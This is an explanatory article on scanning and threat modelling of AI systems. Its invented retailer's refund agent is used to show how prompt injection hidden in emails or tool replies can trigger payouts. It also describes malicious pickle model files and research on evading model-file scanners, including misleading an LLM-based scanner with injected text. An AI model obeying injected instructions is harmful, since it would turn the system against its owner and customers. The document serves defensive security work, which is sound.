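# Vulnerability scanning and threat modelling of AI systems for timely detection and response

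## What is scanned, what is modelled and what counts as a response

Vulnerability scanning and threat modelling are two ways for the owner of a computer system to learn how someone could attack it before anyone does. A vulnerability scan is an automated, repeatable check of a system against a set of known weaknesses or attacks. A threat model is a written account of what the owner wants to protect, who may attack it, how they may do it, and what defences are in place. Both practices are older than language models, and security teams now apply them to AI systems too. These teams hope to find weaknesses they can repair, and also to notice and stop attacks sooner because they already know where the system is weak.

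The term AI system takes in a good deal more than a model. It covers the model together with its files, serving software, instructions, data sources, tools and credentials, and an attacker can start from any of these:

- A model sits on disk as a file of numbers, and some file formats can also hold program code, so an attacker who alters the file can run code on the machine that loads it.
- The serving software consists largely of other people's libraries, and a flaw in one of them can open the whole system.
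- Instructions and input reach the model as text, and an attacker can slip in text that the model then obeys (prompt injection).
- An attacker can poison the data, either the examples that train the model or the documents that the system looks up while it works.
- Tools let the model act, for instance by sending mail or moving money, and a tool with more power than the job needs turns a small trick into a large loss.
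- Keys and passwords connect the system to other services, and a thief who has one can use those services without going near the model.

Several of these routes have little to do with machine learning. The security firm Sophos reports in an early survey of attacks on AI systems that a fault involving Redis, a program that holds data in fast memory, exposed private data from ChatGPT's web server in March 2023. Attackers can also poison training data. In an account of its secure-development rules for AI, Microsoft imagines an attacker who trains a login model to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, so that the picture works as a skeleton key.

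### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched as one run of text. Prompt injection is entry 1427 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. According to the copy of the entry published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, as *CWE 1427*, a model often has no way to tell malicious prompt language from legitimate instructions. An attacker can also reach the model indirectly, by hiding text in a web page or email that the system then fetches. This is called indirect prompt injection.

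A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking and prompt injection use overlapping techniques, but the victims tend to differ. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually wants the forbidden output for themselves, whereas prompt injection turns a system against its owner or another user. Sophos classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but according to the mapping notes on CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page, jailbreaking may have a different root cause and belong under another entry. The distinction matters to a business, which can tolerate a chatbot that someone has talked into writing a rude poem but not one that pays out money at a stranger's command.

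### A retailer's support agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. As an example, an invented retailer uses one for customer support. The agent reads customers' emails, searches a collection of policy documents, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200. To find parcels, it calls a tool server run by an outside tracking firm. A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Everything else runs on the retailer's own machines, using an open-source agent framework, the software that passes text to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The retailer downloaded the model as a file from a public repository.

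In a typical case, a customer writes that a kettle has not arrived. The framework places the email in the model's input, below the retailer's standing instructions. The model returns a request to look up the order, and the framework runs the lookup and adds the result to the input. A second request goes to the tracking firm, whose server returns that the parcel is lost. The model next requests the policy on lost parcels, and then a refund of $35. The framework passes the refund request to the payment service, which pays the customer, and the agent writes to the customer.

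A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The most exposed boundary here is the inbox, since anyone with an email address can send text to the model. Replies from the tracking firm also reach the model, and the retailer controls neither the firm's staff nor its security. Employees write the documents in the policy store, which are only as trustworthy as the people allowed to edit them. New versions of the framework, its libraries and the model file come from the public internet and run with the retailer's own permissions. Data also leaves the system, and a reply to a customer or a query to the tracking firm can reveal one person's details to someone else.

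The easiest boundary to overlook is where the model's output becomes commands for the order database and the payment service. An email can shape that output, so these services should trust it no more than they would trust the email. The $200 limit therefore belongs in the payment service's code, because a successful prompt injection can remove a limit that exists only in the model's instructions. Even in code, the limit caps each refund but not the daily total, so fifty emails could still produce $10,000 in refunds.

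Microsoft argues that AI systems collapse the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. That is about right for the model's input, which combines text from the customer, the tracking firm and the retailer. The claim is too strong for the system as a whole, because the payment service is still a separate program that can make its own checks.

### Vulnerability, threat, exploit and risk

Security people use these terms loosely, and even official definitions vary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that someone could exploit. For AI systems, a vulnerability can be defined simply as a weakness that an attacker can use to make the system do something its owner forbids.

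NIST's *threat* entry defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or disclosure. An exploit is the particular code or text that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Most definitions under NIST's *risk* entry combine how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. If the support agent's payment service never checks whether a refund matches a complaint, that missing check is a vulnerability. Refund fraud is a threat, and the email with a hidden instruction is the exploit. The $200 limit reduces the harm from each attempt, but the likelihood is high because an email costs nothing to send.

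Security posture is the current overall state of a system's exposures, defences and known gaps. NIST's definition also includes the capabilities to react as the situation changes. A retailer with nobody watching the refund log on a Sunday therefore has a worse posture than its scan results suggest.

### CVE entries and the KEV list

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program provides public identifiers for software flaws, so that people who use the same software have a common name for each flaw. Each identifier covers one flaw and has a record that names at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. Software makers, researchers and other bodies authorised by the program assign the identifiers.

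Whether a flaw in an AI system counts as a vulnerability has depended partly on the definition. An older definition, which NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) page reproduces, limits vulnerabilities to weaknesses in "computational logic", such as code. Prompt injection fits this definition poorly because the model has no faulty line of code to correct. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), also include conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. They forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers from deciding based only on the type of technology, including AI. Some prompt injection flaws have received numbers. One record in GCVE's *CWE 1427* listing describes an attacker using prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform where programmers store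 code and discuss problems with it.

Other clauses in the same rules leave gaps that matter to anyone who runs an agent. A product that was never publicly available should not get a CVE entry, so a flaw in the retailer's own refund logic will not appear on any public list, though one in the open-source framework may. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability either, which seems to cover most ways of getting an injection past a text filter.

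Models themselves get little attention in the CVE scheme. According to CVE Board minutes, the Board's AI working group believes that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that when attackers copy a model by querying it many times, the model is working normally and the weakness lies in the access control and output handling around it. This is a sensible way to decide who can fix what, but it also suits companies that release models, because it leaves most of the fixing to whoever deploys them. CVE records are of little help in judging how a model will behave under attack, which has to be tested by attacking it.

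The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but demonstration code and scanning for the flaw do not. A prompt injection route through the retailer's own agent would fail the first condition and probably the last.

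The KEV catalogue is much smaller than the CVE list. It had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' tracker *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. The CVE list gained more than twice that number in an average month of 2025, based on the year's total of 48,171 in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). In the same article, Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, puts the average for early 2026 at 174 new CVEs a day, up from 132 a day in 2025.

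### Scanning, red teaming and monitoring

A scan repeats known checks. A model-file scanner inspects a stored model for code that would run when the file is loaded. A prompt scanner sends many attack prompts to a model or application, evaluates the replies and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeeded. Red teaming is a search for new attacks by people or by programs that adapt to how the system responds. Monitoring means watching a live system used by real customers and perhaps real attackers.

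Peterson (2025), in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming*, argues that file scanning is more predictable than red teaming because a scan gives a definite answer, safe or unsafe, while red teamers do not know what they will find. The same scanner will normally give the same verdict on the same file, but a clean result means only that it recognised nothing bad, not that the file is safe. Peterson, who works in marketing for the AI security firm TrojAI, concedes this by comparing file scans to antivirus software, which catches only known threats. The contrast with red teaming is weaker still when the scan targets a running model, since, as Peterson notes, the same input can produce three different outputs in three tries. An agent that passes a prompt scan on Monday may therefore fail it on Tuesday though nobody has changed anything.

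The retailer could use all of these. It could run an overnight prompt scan with a few hundred stock injections after every change to the agent. A red team might notice the free-text delivery note in the tracking firm's replies and hide an instruction there. Monitoring could detect a refund on an order that nobody had complained about.

### Why a scan needs a threat model

A scan lists weak points, but a threat model is needed to show which of them an attacker could reach from outside and what the attacker would gain. Because the threat model traces the whole route of an attack, it also shows where the attack would leave evidence. Without a scan, though, nobody has checked whether the routes in the model are really open. NIST's *risk assessment* entry describes an exercise that incorporates both threat and vulnerability analyses.

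Defenders of ordinary software have come to the same view because they face so many flaws. In the CVE Program's (2026) notes from a July forum, Ray Carney of the security firm Tenable observes that a CVE record shows that a flaw exists but not whether to fix it first. An organisation also needs to know whether attackers are using the flaw and whether they can reach it in its own environment. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another security firm, points out that a weakness can become more serious when combined with others.

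A month earlier, CISA (2026) had required US federal civilian agencies to rank vulnerabilities. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets the urgency of a fix by four factors: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. The shortest deadline is three days. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says it applies when at least three of the four factors are met, while ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) describes cases that meet all four. Federal News Network also reports that 1% of the vulnerabilities CISA analysed at one agency needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Because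 these shares come from a single unnamed agency, they give only a rough idea of how much of a raw scan result can wait.

CISA's factors amount to a very small threat model that is identical for every agency. They would adequately rank a vulnerability in the support agent's framework, but they don't cover refunds or customers' addresses, where the retailer stands to lose most.

Not everyone at the CVE forum favoured more ranking. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One argued that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it, and reported that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes. If repairs become that easy, there is much less reason to rank flaws, but this applies only to flaws that can be repaired. No patch permanently prevents prompt injection, so the retailer has to decide which tools to restrict, what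 to log and when to involve a person, and it needs more than a list of findings to make those decisions.

### Detection and containment

Detection is noticing that an attack is under way or has already happened, often through a detection rule, which raises an alert when logs or live activity meet a set condition. Containment stops an attack from spreading before its cause is fully known. NIST's *incident response* page divides incident handling into Detect, Respond and Recover, and containment is part of the response. Scanning and threat modelling belong to preparation, the broader risk management that supports this cycle but is not part of it. Applying a patch is not containment. ExecutiveGov notes CISA's warning that a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so the directive requires a check for earlier break-ins in the worst cases.

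Suppose a prompt scan finds that the support agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. The threat model shows the attack route running from the inbox through the model to the payment service. A thief who wants money has to get a refund, which leaves a record at the payment service. The retailer could therefore write a rule that raises an alert whenever the agent refunds an order whose buyer has not contacted the retailer that week. When an alert comes, a member of staff switches off only the refund tool, so the agent can still answer customers' questions about their parcels while staff look for the email responsible.

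## Scanning and threat modelling before language models, 1995 to 2022

Different groups developed vulnerability scanning and threat modelling. Network administrators wrote scanning programs to find which of their machines an intruder could currently enter. Software designers used threat modelling to catch mistakes in products that they had not finished building and so could not yet scan.

### How a network scanner works

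Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, while working on *Admin guide to cracking*, a paper that encouraged administrators to look at their own site as an intruder would. *satan* (Venema, 1995) describes SATAN as a tool that recognises several common network problems and reports them without exploiting them.

According to the program's documentation, *SATAN Architecture*, the user names a target machine and SATAN runs small test programs, called probes, against it. Each probe returns facts, for example that the machine accepts file transfers. SATAN then applies rules to those facts to derive further facts, choose more probes and sometimes add new targets. It repeats this process until nothing new comes up.

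When a probe found a mail server, SATAN could often identify its version from the banner, a line of text the server sent to every caller. It compared that version with a list of versions known to have problems and reported any match. Other rules checked settings, such as whether a stranger could write to a public file directory. Scans came in light, normal and heavy levels, and the documentation listed a fourth, breaking into systems, that Farmer and Venema had not implemented.

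CIAC's *SATAN Password Disclosure* (1995), a bulletin from the US Department of Energy's incident team, lists only 13 checks for version 1.1.1 of the SATAN scanner. One check concerns a flaw in SATAN itself, which let anyone who learned the password for its browser interface run commands on the administrator's machine, typically with full privileges. CIAC told users to upgrade and keep the password secret.

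Renaud Deraison announced a second free scanner, Nessus, in April 1998. It had 50 checks at first, according to Tenable's *The growth of vulnerability assessment*, and over 400 by the time Deraison (2000) announced the first full version in *Nessus 1.0 released*. Each check was a separate plugin, usually a short script, so administrators could update the scanner by downloading a few files.

Nessus relied less on what a machine disclosed about itself. According to the Nessus Project, the scanner would attempt the exploit instead of going by the version number, and would find a web server even on an unusual port. Deraison and Jordan Hrycaj's *Nessus* (USENIX, 2000) adds that these attacks only test for a weakness and do not break in. Matching versions is quick and mostly harmless, but it gives a false alarm when a supplier has fixed a flaw without changing the version number. A test attack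 gives better evidence, but it can crash the service.

Either way, a scanner can find a flaw only if somebody has already discovered it and written a check for it. Scanners also don't take a machine's purpose into account, so they report the same flaw in the same way on a payroll server and on a spare machine.

### What a CVSS score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10 so that administrators can compare findings. It belongs to FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams, and dates from 2004, according to FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 (2019).

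The core of the system is the base score, which mainly combines exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on how remotely someone can attack, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated none, low or high. A further setting, scope, raises the score when the damage crosses a trust boundary into a component with its own access control.

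One of FIRST's examples is a web server that discloses the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a simple request. The attack works over the network, is easy, and needs no privileges and no help from a user. The loss of confidentiality is high, integrity and availability are unaffected, and the scope does not change. With the weights that FIRST assigns to these answers, the calculation runs:

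- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Base score = 3.60 + 3.89, or 7.48 before rounding of the parts, which rounds up to 7.5 ("High")

Two optional groups of metrics adjust this figure. An official patch multiplies it by 0.95, which gives 7.2 after rounding up. If no patch exists but the owner keeps nothing confidential on the server, the score falls to 5.7.

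The 7.5 measures how severe the flaw is in a reasonable worst case. Risk also depends on whether anyone wants to attack this server, what stands in the way and how much harm a breach would do. FIRST excludes the number of customers, money lost and threats to life from CVSS, and its guide warns against using the score alone to assess risk. Organisations have nonetheless come close to doing so. From 2007, the payment card industry's security standard required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. Auditors can check this rule easily, but it applies the same threshold to a harmless test machine as to a till.

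Reporting scores to one decimal place also overstates the method's precision. FIRST's experts first sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to fit a formula to their judgements, accepting deviations of up to 0.5. The gap between 7.5 and 7.2 is therefore within the formula's tolerance. Version 4.0, set out in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), keeps the 0 to 10 scale but asks publishers to mark a score based only on the base metrics as "CVSS-B".

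### From a diagram to STRIDE's six questions

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) told Microsoft's teams to identify threats from a product's design first, then look for vulnerabilities in the implementation, and then close the gaps. They sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE. The paper appeared in an internal journal and was not public for over a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

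*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, combined STRIDE with data-flow diagrams of the product, which the 1999 paper does not ask teams to draw. The diagrams show the people and outside systems that use the product, the programs that process data and the places that store it, with arrows for the data moving between them.

The invented retailer from the previous section can serve again, some fifteen years before it had a support agent. Customers claim refunds through a form on its website. The website stores each claim in a database, a clerk reviews it in an internal program, and that program instructs the payment service. On the diagram, the designers mark a trust boundary between the customer's browser and the website, and another where the clerk's program sends commands to the payment service. They then go through the parts and arrows with six questions:

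| Category | Question about the refund system | A weakness that would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as a clerk? | Passwords cross the network unencrypted |
| Tampering | Can someone alter a claim after approval? | The database does not check who makes a change |
| Repudiation | Can a clerk approve a false claim and deny it later? | The program keeps no log of approvals |
| Information disclosure | Can one customer read another's claim? | The website checks that visitors have logged in, but not whose claim they open |
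| Denial of service | Can someone stop refunds from going out? | Nothing limits how many claims one sender can file |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a customer gain a clerk's powers? | An oversized entry in the form overwrites the program's memory and runs as code |

Repudiation, which Kohnfelder and Garg called "repudiability", is most closely connected to detection, because the weakness is often a missing record. One of their examples is a system that does not log failed logins, so nobody notices an attacker guessing passwords. They did not expect teams to fix everything, and wrote that a team could often reasonably leave denial of service alone if it identified each case and justified the decision.

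STRIDE took some learning even inside Microsoft. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, an engineer recalls that in early meetings the team looked for a spoofing threat, a tampering threat and so on for each element of the diagram. They did this because they did not yet see the categories as a way to group threats. The method also depends on an accurate diagram. If a programmer adds a direct connection between the website and the payment service but the diagram doesn't show it, nobody will ask about it.

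### A small attack tree

STRIDE lists threats but does not show which route an attacker would choose. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) offered a way to work that out. The attacker's goal sits at the top of a tree, with the ways of reaching it underneath. At an OR node, the attacker needs only one branch, so the node's cost is that of its cheapest branch. At an AND node, the attacker needs every branch, so the node's cost is the sum of its branches' costs.

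For the retailer's old refund system, with made-up costs to the attacker, a tree might look like this:

- Get a false refund paid (OR): **$450**
  - Bribe a clerk: $1,000
  - Break into the payment service: $5,000
  - Use a clerk's account (AND): $450
    - Get onto the office network: $400
    - Get the clerk's password (OR): $50
      - Trick the clerk with a fake login page: $200
      - Buy the password from an earlier leak: $50

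The cheapest path is to buy a leaked password and get onto the office network. If the retailer also requires a one-time login code, which costs $900 to steal, using the account costs $1,350. The cost of the whole attack rises only to $1,000, however, because bribery is now the cheapest route. Strengthening the login further would not stop an attacker who is willing to bribe, but it might stop others, such as bored graduate students, who Schneier notes usually don't resort to bribery. He insists that a tree is useful only together with knowledge of the attackers.

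Schneier's main example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but his tree contained many attacks that were easier than breaking a key, such as recording what the victim types. He also admits that an analyst can always forget an attack. This is worse than getting an attack's cost wrong, because the calculation treats a forgotten attack as impossible. Scans can correct some of the cost estimates. If a scan finds a well-known flaw in the payment service, for example, the $5,000 estimate is far too high.

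### What machine learning changed

A classifier is a program that has learned from examples to sort its inputs, for instance into spam and ordinary mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong. For a classifier f and an original input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). If the input is a picture and the limit is small enough, a person may not see the change. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, credit the discovery of adversarial examples to two 2013 papers, one by Szegedy and colleagues and one by Biggio and colleagues.

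This was difficult to catch with either scanning or threat modelling. The classifier's code runs as written, so there is no faulty version for a scanner to match. A typical STRIDE diagram would show the training data as a trusted internal store.

Microsoft's engineers tried to fit machine learning into the existing threat modelling process. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told reviewers to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its supplier. One of their review questions is "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" They considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because the field lacked standard ways to detect and counter it.

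The guidance lists 11 threats and gives each a parallel in conventional security, so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss them without learning each other's field. An input that forces a wrong answer chosen by the attacker corresponds to remote elevation of privilege and is rated critical, while one that causes random errors is closer to a temporary denial of service. The parallels do not always fit. The parallel for copying a model through repeated queries ends in a question mark, and Marshall and colleagues treat inferring whether a person's record was in the training data as a privacy issue, not a security one.

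Marshall and colleagues also noted that detection is difficult when attackers prepare adversarial inputs on a similar model of their own, because the owner's logs may show no sign of it. The guidance suggests countering attackers who have to practise on the live model by setting a minimum time between queries and raising alerts when several classifiers disagree sharply about inputs from the same user. Even so, Marshall and colleagues judged the ordinary software under a model easier to attack than the learning itself.

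Tools for testing models came from research. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an open-source Python library, hosted on IBM's GitHub page, with attacks, defences, detectors and metrics for classifiers built with most of the popular machine-learning packages. A tester connects a classifier, runs a published attack on sample inputs and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. The tester can then add a defence and repeat the attack.

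In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line tool that runs attacks from this library and from TextAttack, a similar library for text. Microsoft listed "vulnerability scanning for AI systems" as one of its uses. Security staff could run the same attacks repeatedly to set a baseline, then measure progress as they fixed weaknesses. Counterfit also logged its attacks. Microsoft's red team used the tool to replay techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that MITRE later developed into ATLAS. Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) introduced a framework for assessing risk, released that December with an update to Counterfit.

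Microsoft justified the tool with a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. The survey shows a gap in preparation but gives little information about how many attacks were happening. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites an interview study of 15 practitioners that found evidence of rudimentary attacks, and acknowledges that many of the settings researchers had studied were rather artificial.

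Counterfit would have looked familiar to a Nessus user, but its results mean something different. A Nessus plugin runs a known test for a known flaw, whereas many attacks on classifiers are searches that repeatedly alter an input and check the model's answer. If a search fails, a longer one may still succeed.

### Assumptions that language models would break

SATAN and Nessus treat a flaw as either present or absent, such as whether a public directory accepts files from strangers. Adversarial examples had already weakened this assumption, since a classifier that withstands a small change to a picture may fail under a slightly larger one. Language models weaken it further because an attacker can phrase the same malicious request in countless ways, and a model that refuses a thousand of them may still comply with another.

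Scanning also assumes that the same test gives the same result. In CVSS version 3.1, FIRST rates an attack as low in complexity when the attacker "can expect repeatable success". In version 4.0, FIRST allows for attacks that may need several attempts, such as those that depend on exact timing, but treats them as a special condition. A trained image classifier usually gives the same picture the same label every time, whereas language models commonly choose their words partly at random. This makes a baseline like the one Counterfit offered hard to interpret, because a drop in successful attacks may be due to chance rather than a real improvement.

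The third assumption is that someone can patch the flaw. CIAC could tell SATAN's users to upgrade, and CVSS version 3.1 has a metric for the state of the repair, from "unavailable" through "workaround" and "temporary fix" to "official fix". The defences that Marshall and colleagues list for adversarial examples, such as training on known attacks, mostly make a model harder to fool without removing the weakness. Kohnfelder and Garg gave untrusted data that runs as code as an example of elevation of privilege. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty line. Prompt injection has no such line, so it would stay at "workaround" on the CVSS scale indefinitely.

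## Scanning model files for hidden code, 2021 to 2026

A malicious model file usually contains instructions that run when somebody loads it, so a scanner has something definite to find, unlike with prompt injection. This is closer to older scanning practice, since a tool can compare the file's contents with a list of known dangers.

The hypothetical retailer has good reason to scan its downloaded model, because the model loads on a machine that also holds the keys to the order database and the payment service. Code hidden in the model file could copy those keys before the agent answers its first email.

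### How loading a model runs code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file holds a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as making a list, but the dangerous ones import a function from any Python library on the machine and call it with arguments stored in the file.

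Pickle allows this because some models are complicated objects that need a library's own functions to reassemble them. But the format does not limit a file to functions that build models, so a file can also call one that passes commands to the operating system. *Pickle Scanning*, part of the documentation of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, includes a demonstration in which a file holds a message for a friend and an added instruction prints a taunt before the message loads as normal. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, so the user would see only a working model.

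*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011. Researchers have since found malicious models on Hugging Face that steal passwords, collect details of the host machine or give the attacker remote control of it.

### Reading the instructions without running them

A static model-file scanner lists a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the name of every function the file would import against a list. ModelScan, from the security firm Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, first released in 2021, now accepts only functions on a short permitted list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, combines the two approaches, as Qin, Li and colleagues note in *DITTO* (2026). Hugging Face shows the imports next to each file and highlights suspicious ones, but warns that the scan is "not 100%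 foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

A dynamic scanner loads the model on an isolated machine and records the resulting system calls. One such tool, ModelTracer, raises an alert if the model file starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions, regardless of which Python function the attacker used. But the scanner has to run the malicious code, and it records only what the code does during that one test, so code that detects a test machine can evade the scanner by doing nothing.

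PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a third kind of defence, a restricted loader called the weights-only unpickler. While loading a file, it blocks any import that is not on a short permitted list, but it does not report whether the file is malicious. PyTorch has used it by default since version 2.6.

### Why forbidden lists fail, and PickleBall's alternative

Kellas and colleagues tested these defences on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious files. Five used dangerous functions that were not on its list. Three used an ordinary function to load more malicious content while running, which a scanner that reads only the first file cannot detect. ModelScan missed the ninth because it stopped reading too early, a bug that its developers can fix.

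Kellas and colleagues consider the two main causes inherent in forbidden lists, and other developers agree about the first. According to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), an effective list would need to cover almost every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, works out which functions a benign model of a given type needs and blocks the rest. The user names the library and the type of model that the file should contain. PickleBall then reads the library's source code, starting from the definition of that type:

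1. If the definition names a function for rebuilding the object, PickleBall permits the file to import and call that function.
2. Otherwise, it permits the file to import the type itself, and adds the type's variants and the types of its parts to a queue.
3. It examines each type in the queue in the same way until there are none left.

PickleBall produces one list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For flair, a text-analysis library, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. When the model loads, PickleBall replaces any unlisted import with an inert placeholder, which raises an error only if something tries to use it. A benign model can therefore still load if it contains unexpected but unused training data.

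PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's restricted loader. It typically slowed loading by less than 2%. The perfect score on malicious models is limited evidence of how PickleBall would handle targeted attacks, because two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of them and nobody had designed those to beat PickleBall. An attacker who knew which functions PickleBall permits could try to build an attack from them. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but do not rule one out. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them properly.

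The 51 benign models that failed to load are a more immediate problem. Most belong to YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, and often fail because names in the files are inconsistent. Users who can't load a model they need are likely to turn the protection off. The developers of the flair library have already turned off PyTorch's restricted loader because it rejects the library's own models.

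### ShadowPickle and the limits of a list

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tried to defeat lists of permitted code as well as lists of forbidden code. They added malicious instructions to 1,000 popular models in three ways, producing 3,000 malicious files. Some files called an obscure public library that can run commands, and others relied on a companion file supplied with the model. The rest required the victim to install a package that replaced a standard part of Python. Most scanners trust that part, so the model file appeared to use nothing suspicious.

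Across five open-source tools, the attack went undetected in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests. The rate was 63% for files that relied on a replaced part of Python. Rates varied widely between the tools. In the table, the 2025 figures come from Kellas and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Pradhan and colleagues. For the two loaders, a false alarm means the tool refused to load a benign model.

| Tool | Missed, 2025 (of 84) | False alarms, 2025 (of 252) | Missed, 2026 (of 3,000) | False alarms, 2026 (of 3,000) |
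|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 3,000 | 0 |
| PickleScan | not tested | not tested | 3,000 | 0 |
| Fickling | not tested | not tested | 0 | 2,834 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 | 319 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0 | 95 | 961 | 54 |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | not tested | not tested |

Fickling caught every malicious file in 2026 because it flags almost every file, so its warnings are useless for choosing a model. The zeros for false alarms also need some caution, because Pradhan and colleagues chose benign models that Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged. ModelTracer probably did better in 2026 because most of the attacks started programs or opened connections. The 2025 set included files that only read or wrote data, which ModelTracer ignores.

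Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded sample files to Hugging Face, which runs five scanners. None flagged the basic attack that used a replaced part of Python, but PickleScan marked the other two types of attack as suspicious. PickleScan's results can differ there because the Hugging Face version also uses an allowlist.

All three attacks need substantial help from the victim. Two require the user to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, although some legitimate models require this too. The third requires the user to install the attacker's package, and an attacker who can arrange that could put the malicious code in the package instead of the model. The third attack still shows that a permitted list is only as trustworthy as the machine's Python installation, which a file scanner does not check.

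Scanners do much better against less careful attackers. In another test by Pradhan and colleagues, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face. But attackers can download the same open-source scanners and adjust a file until it passes. ReversingLabs, another security firm, found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe.

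### False alarms and files that scanners cannot open

Qin and colleagues collected 9,544 pickle files from popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of them "unsafe", but the researchers inspected those files and found all 21 harmless. Most were YOLO models that use a general Python function for looking up an object's attributes. Attackers use the same function, so finding its name in a file doesn't show whether the file is malicious.

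Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, examines what a model file would do with each function. It simulates the loading process without running anything dangerous, extracts the steps that matter for security, and has a language model judge whether they fit normal model loading. On 92 malicious and 959 benign files, DITTO caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged about seven benign ones. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the benign files it could scan. DITTO took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a fraction of a second.

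This accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, though these were mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack. An attacker could also use prompt injection, writing text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt, but a single test is weak evidence that it would resist others.

The test set also included seven malicious files that ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not scan because of how the files were packaged, although model-loading software could still open them. The published error rates do not count these failures as misses, so PickleScan's rate of 0% understates its failures. The retailer should reject any file that its scanner cannot read.

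### Formats that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that describes the blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions, so an attacker can't use it to call a function when it is loaded, and scanners don't need to maintain a list of unsafe functions for it.

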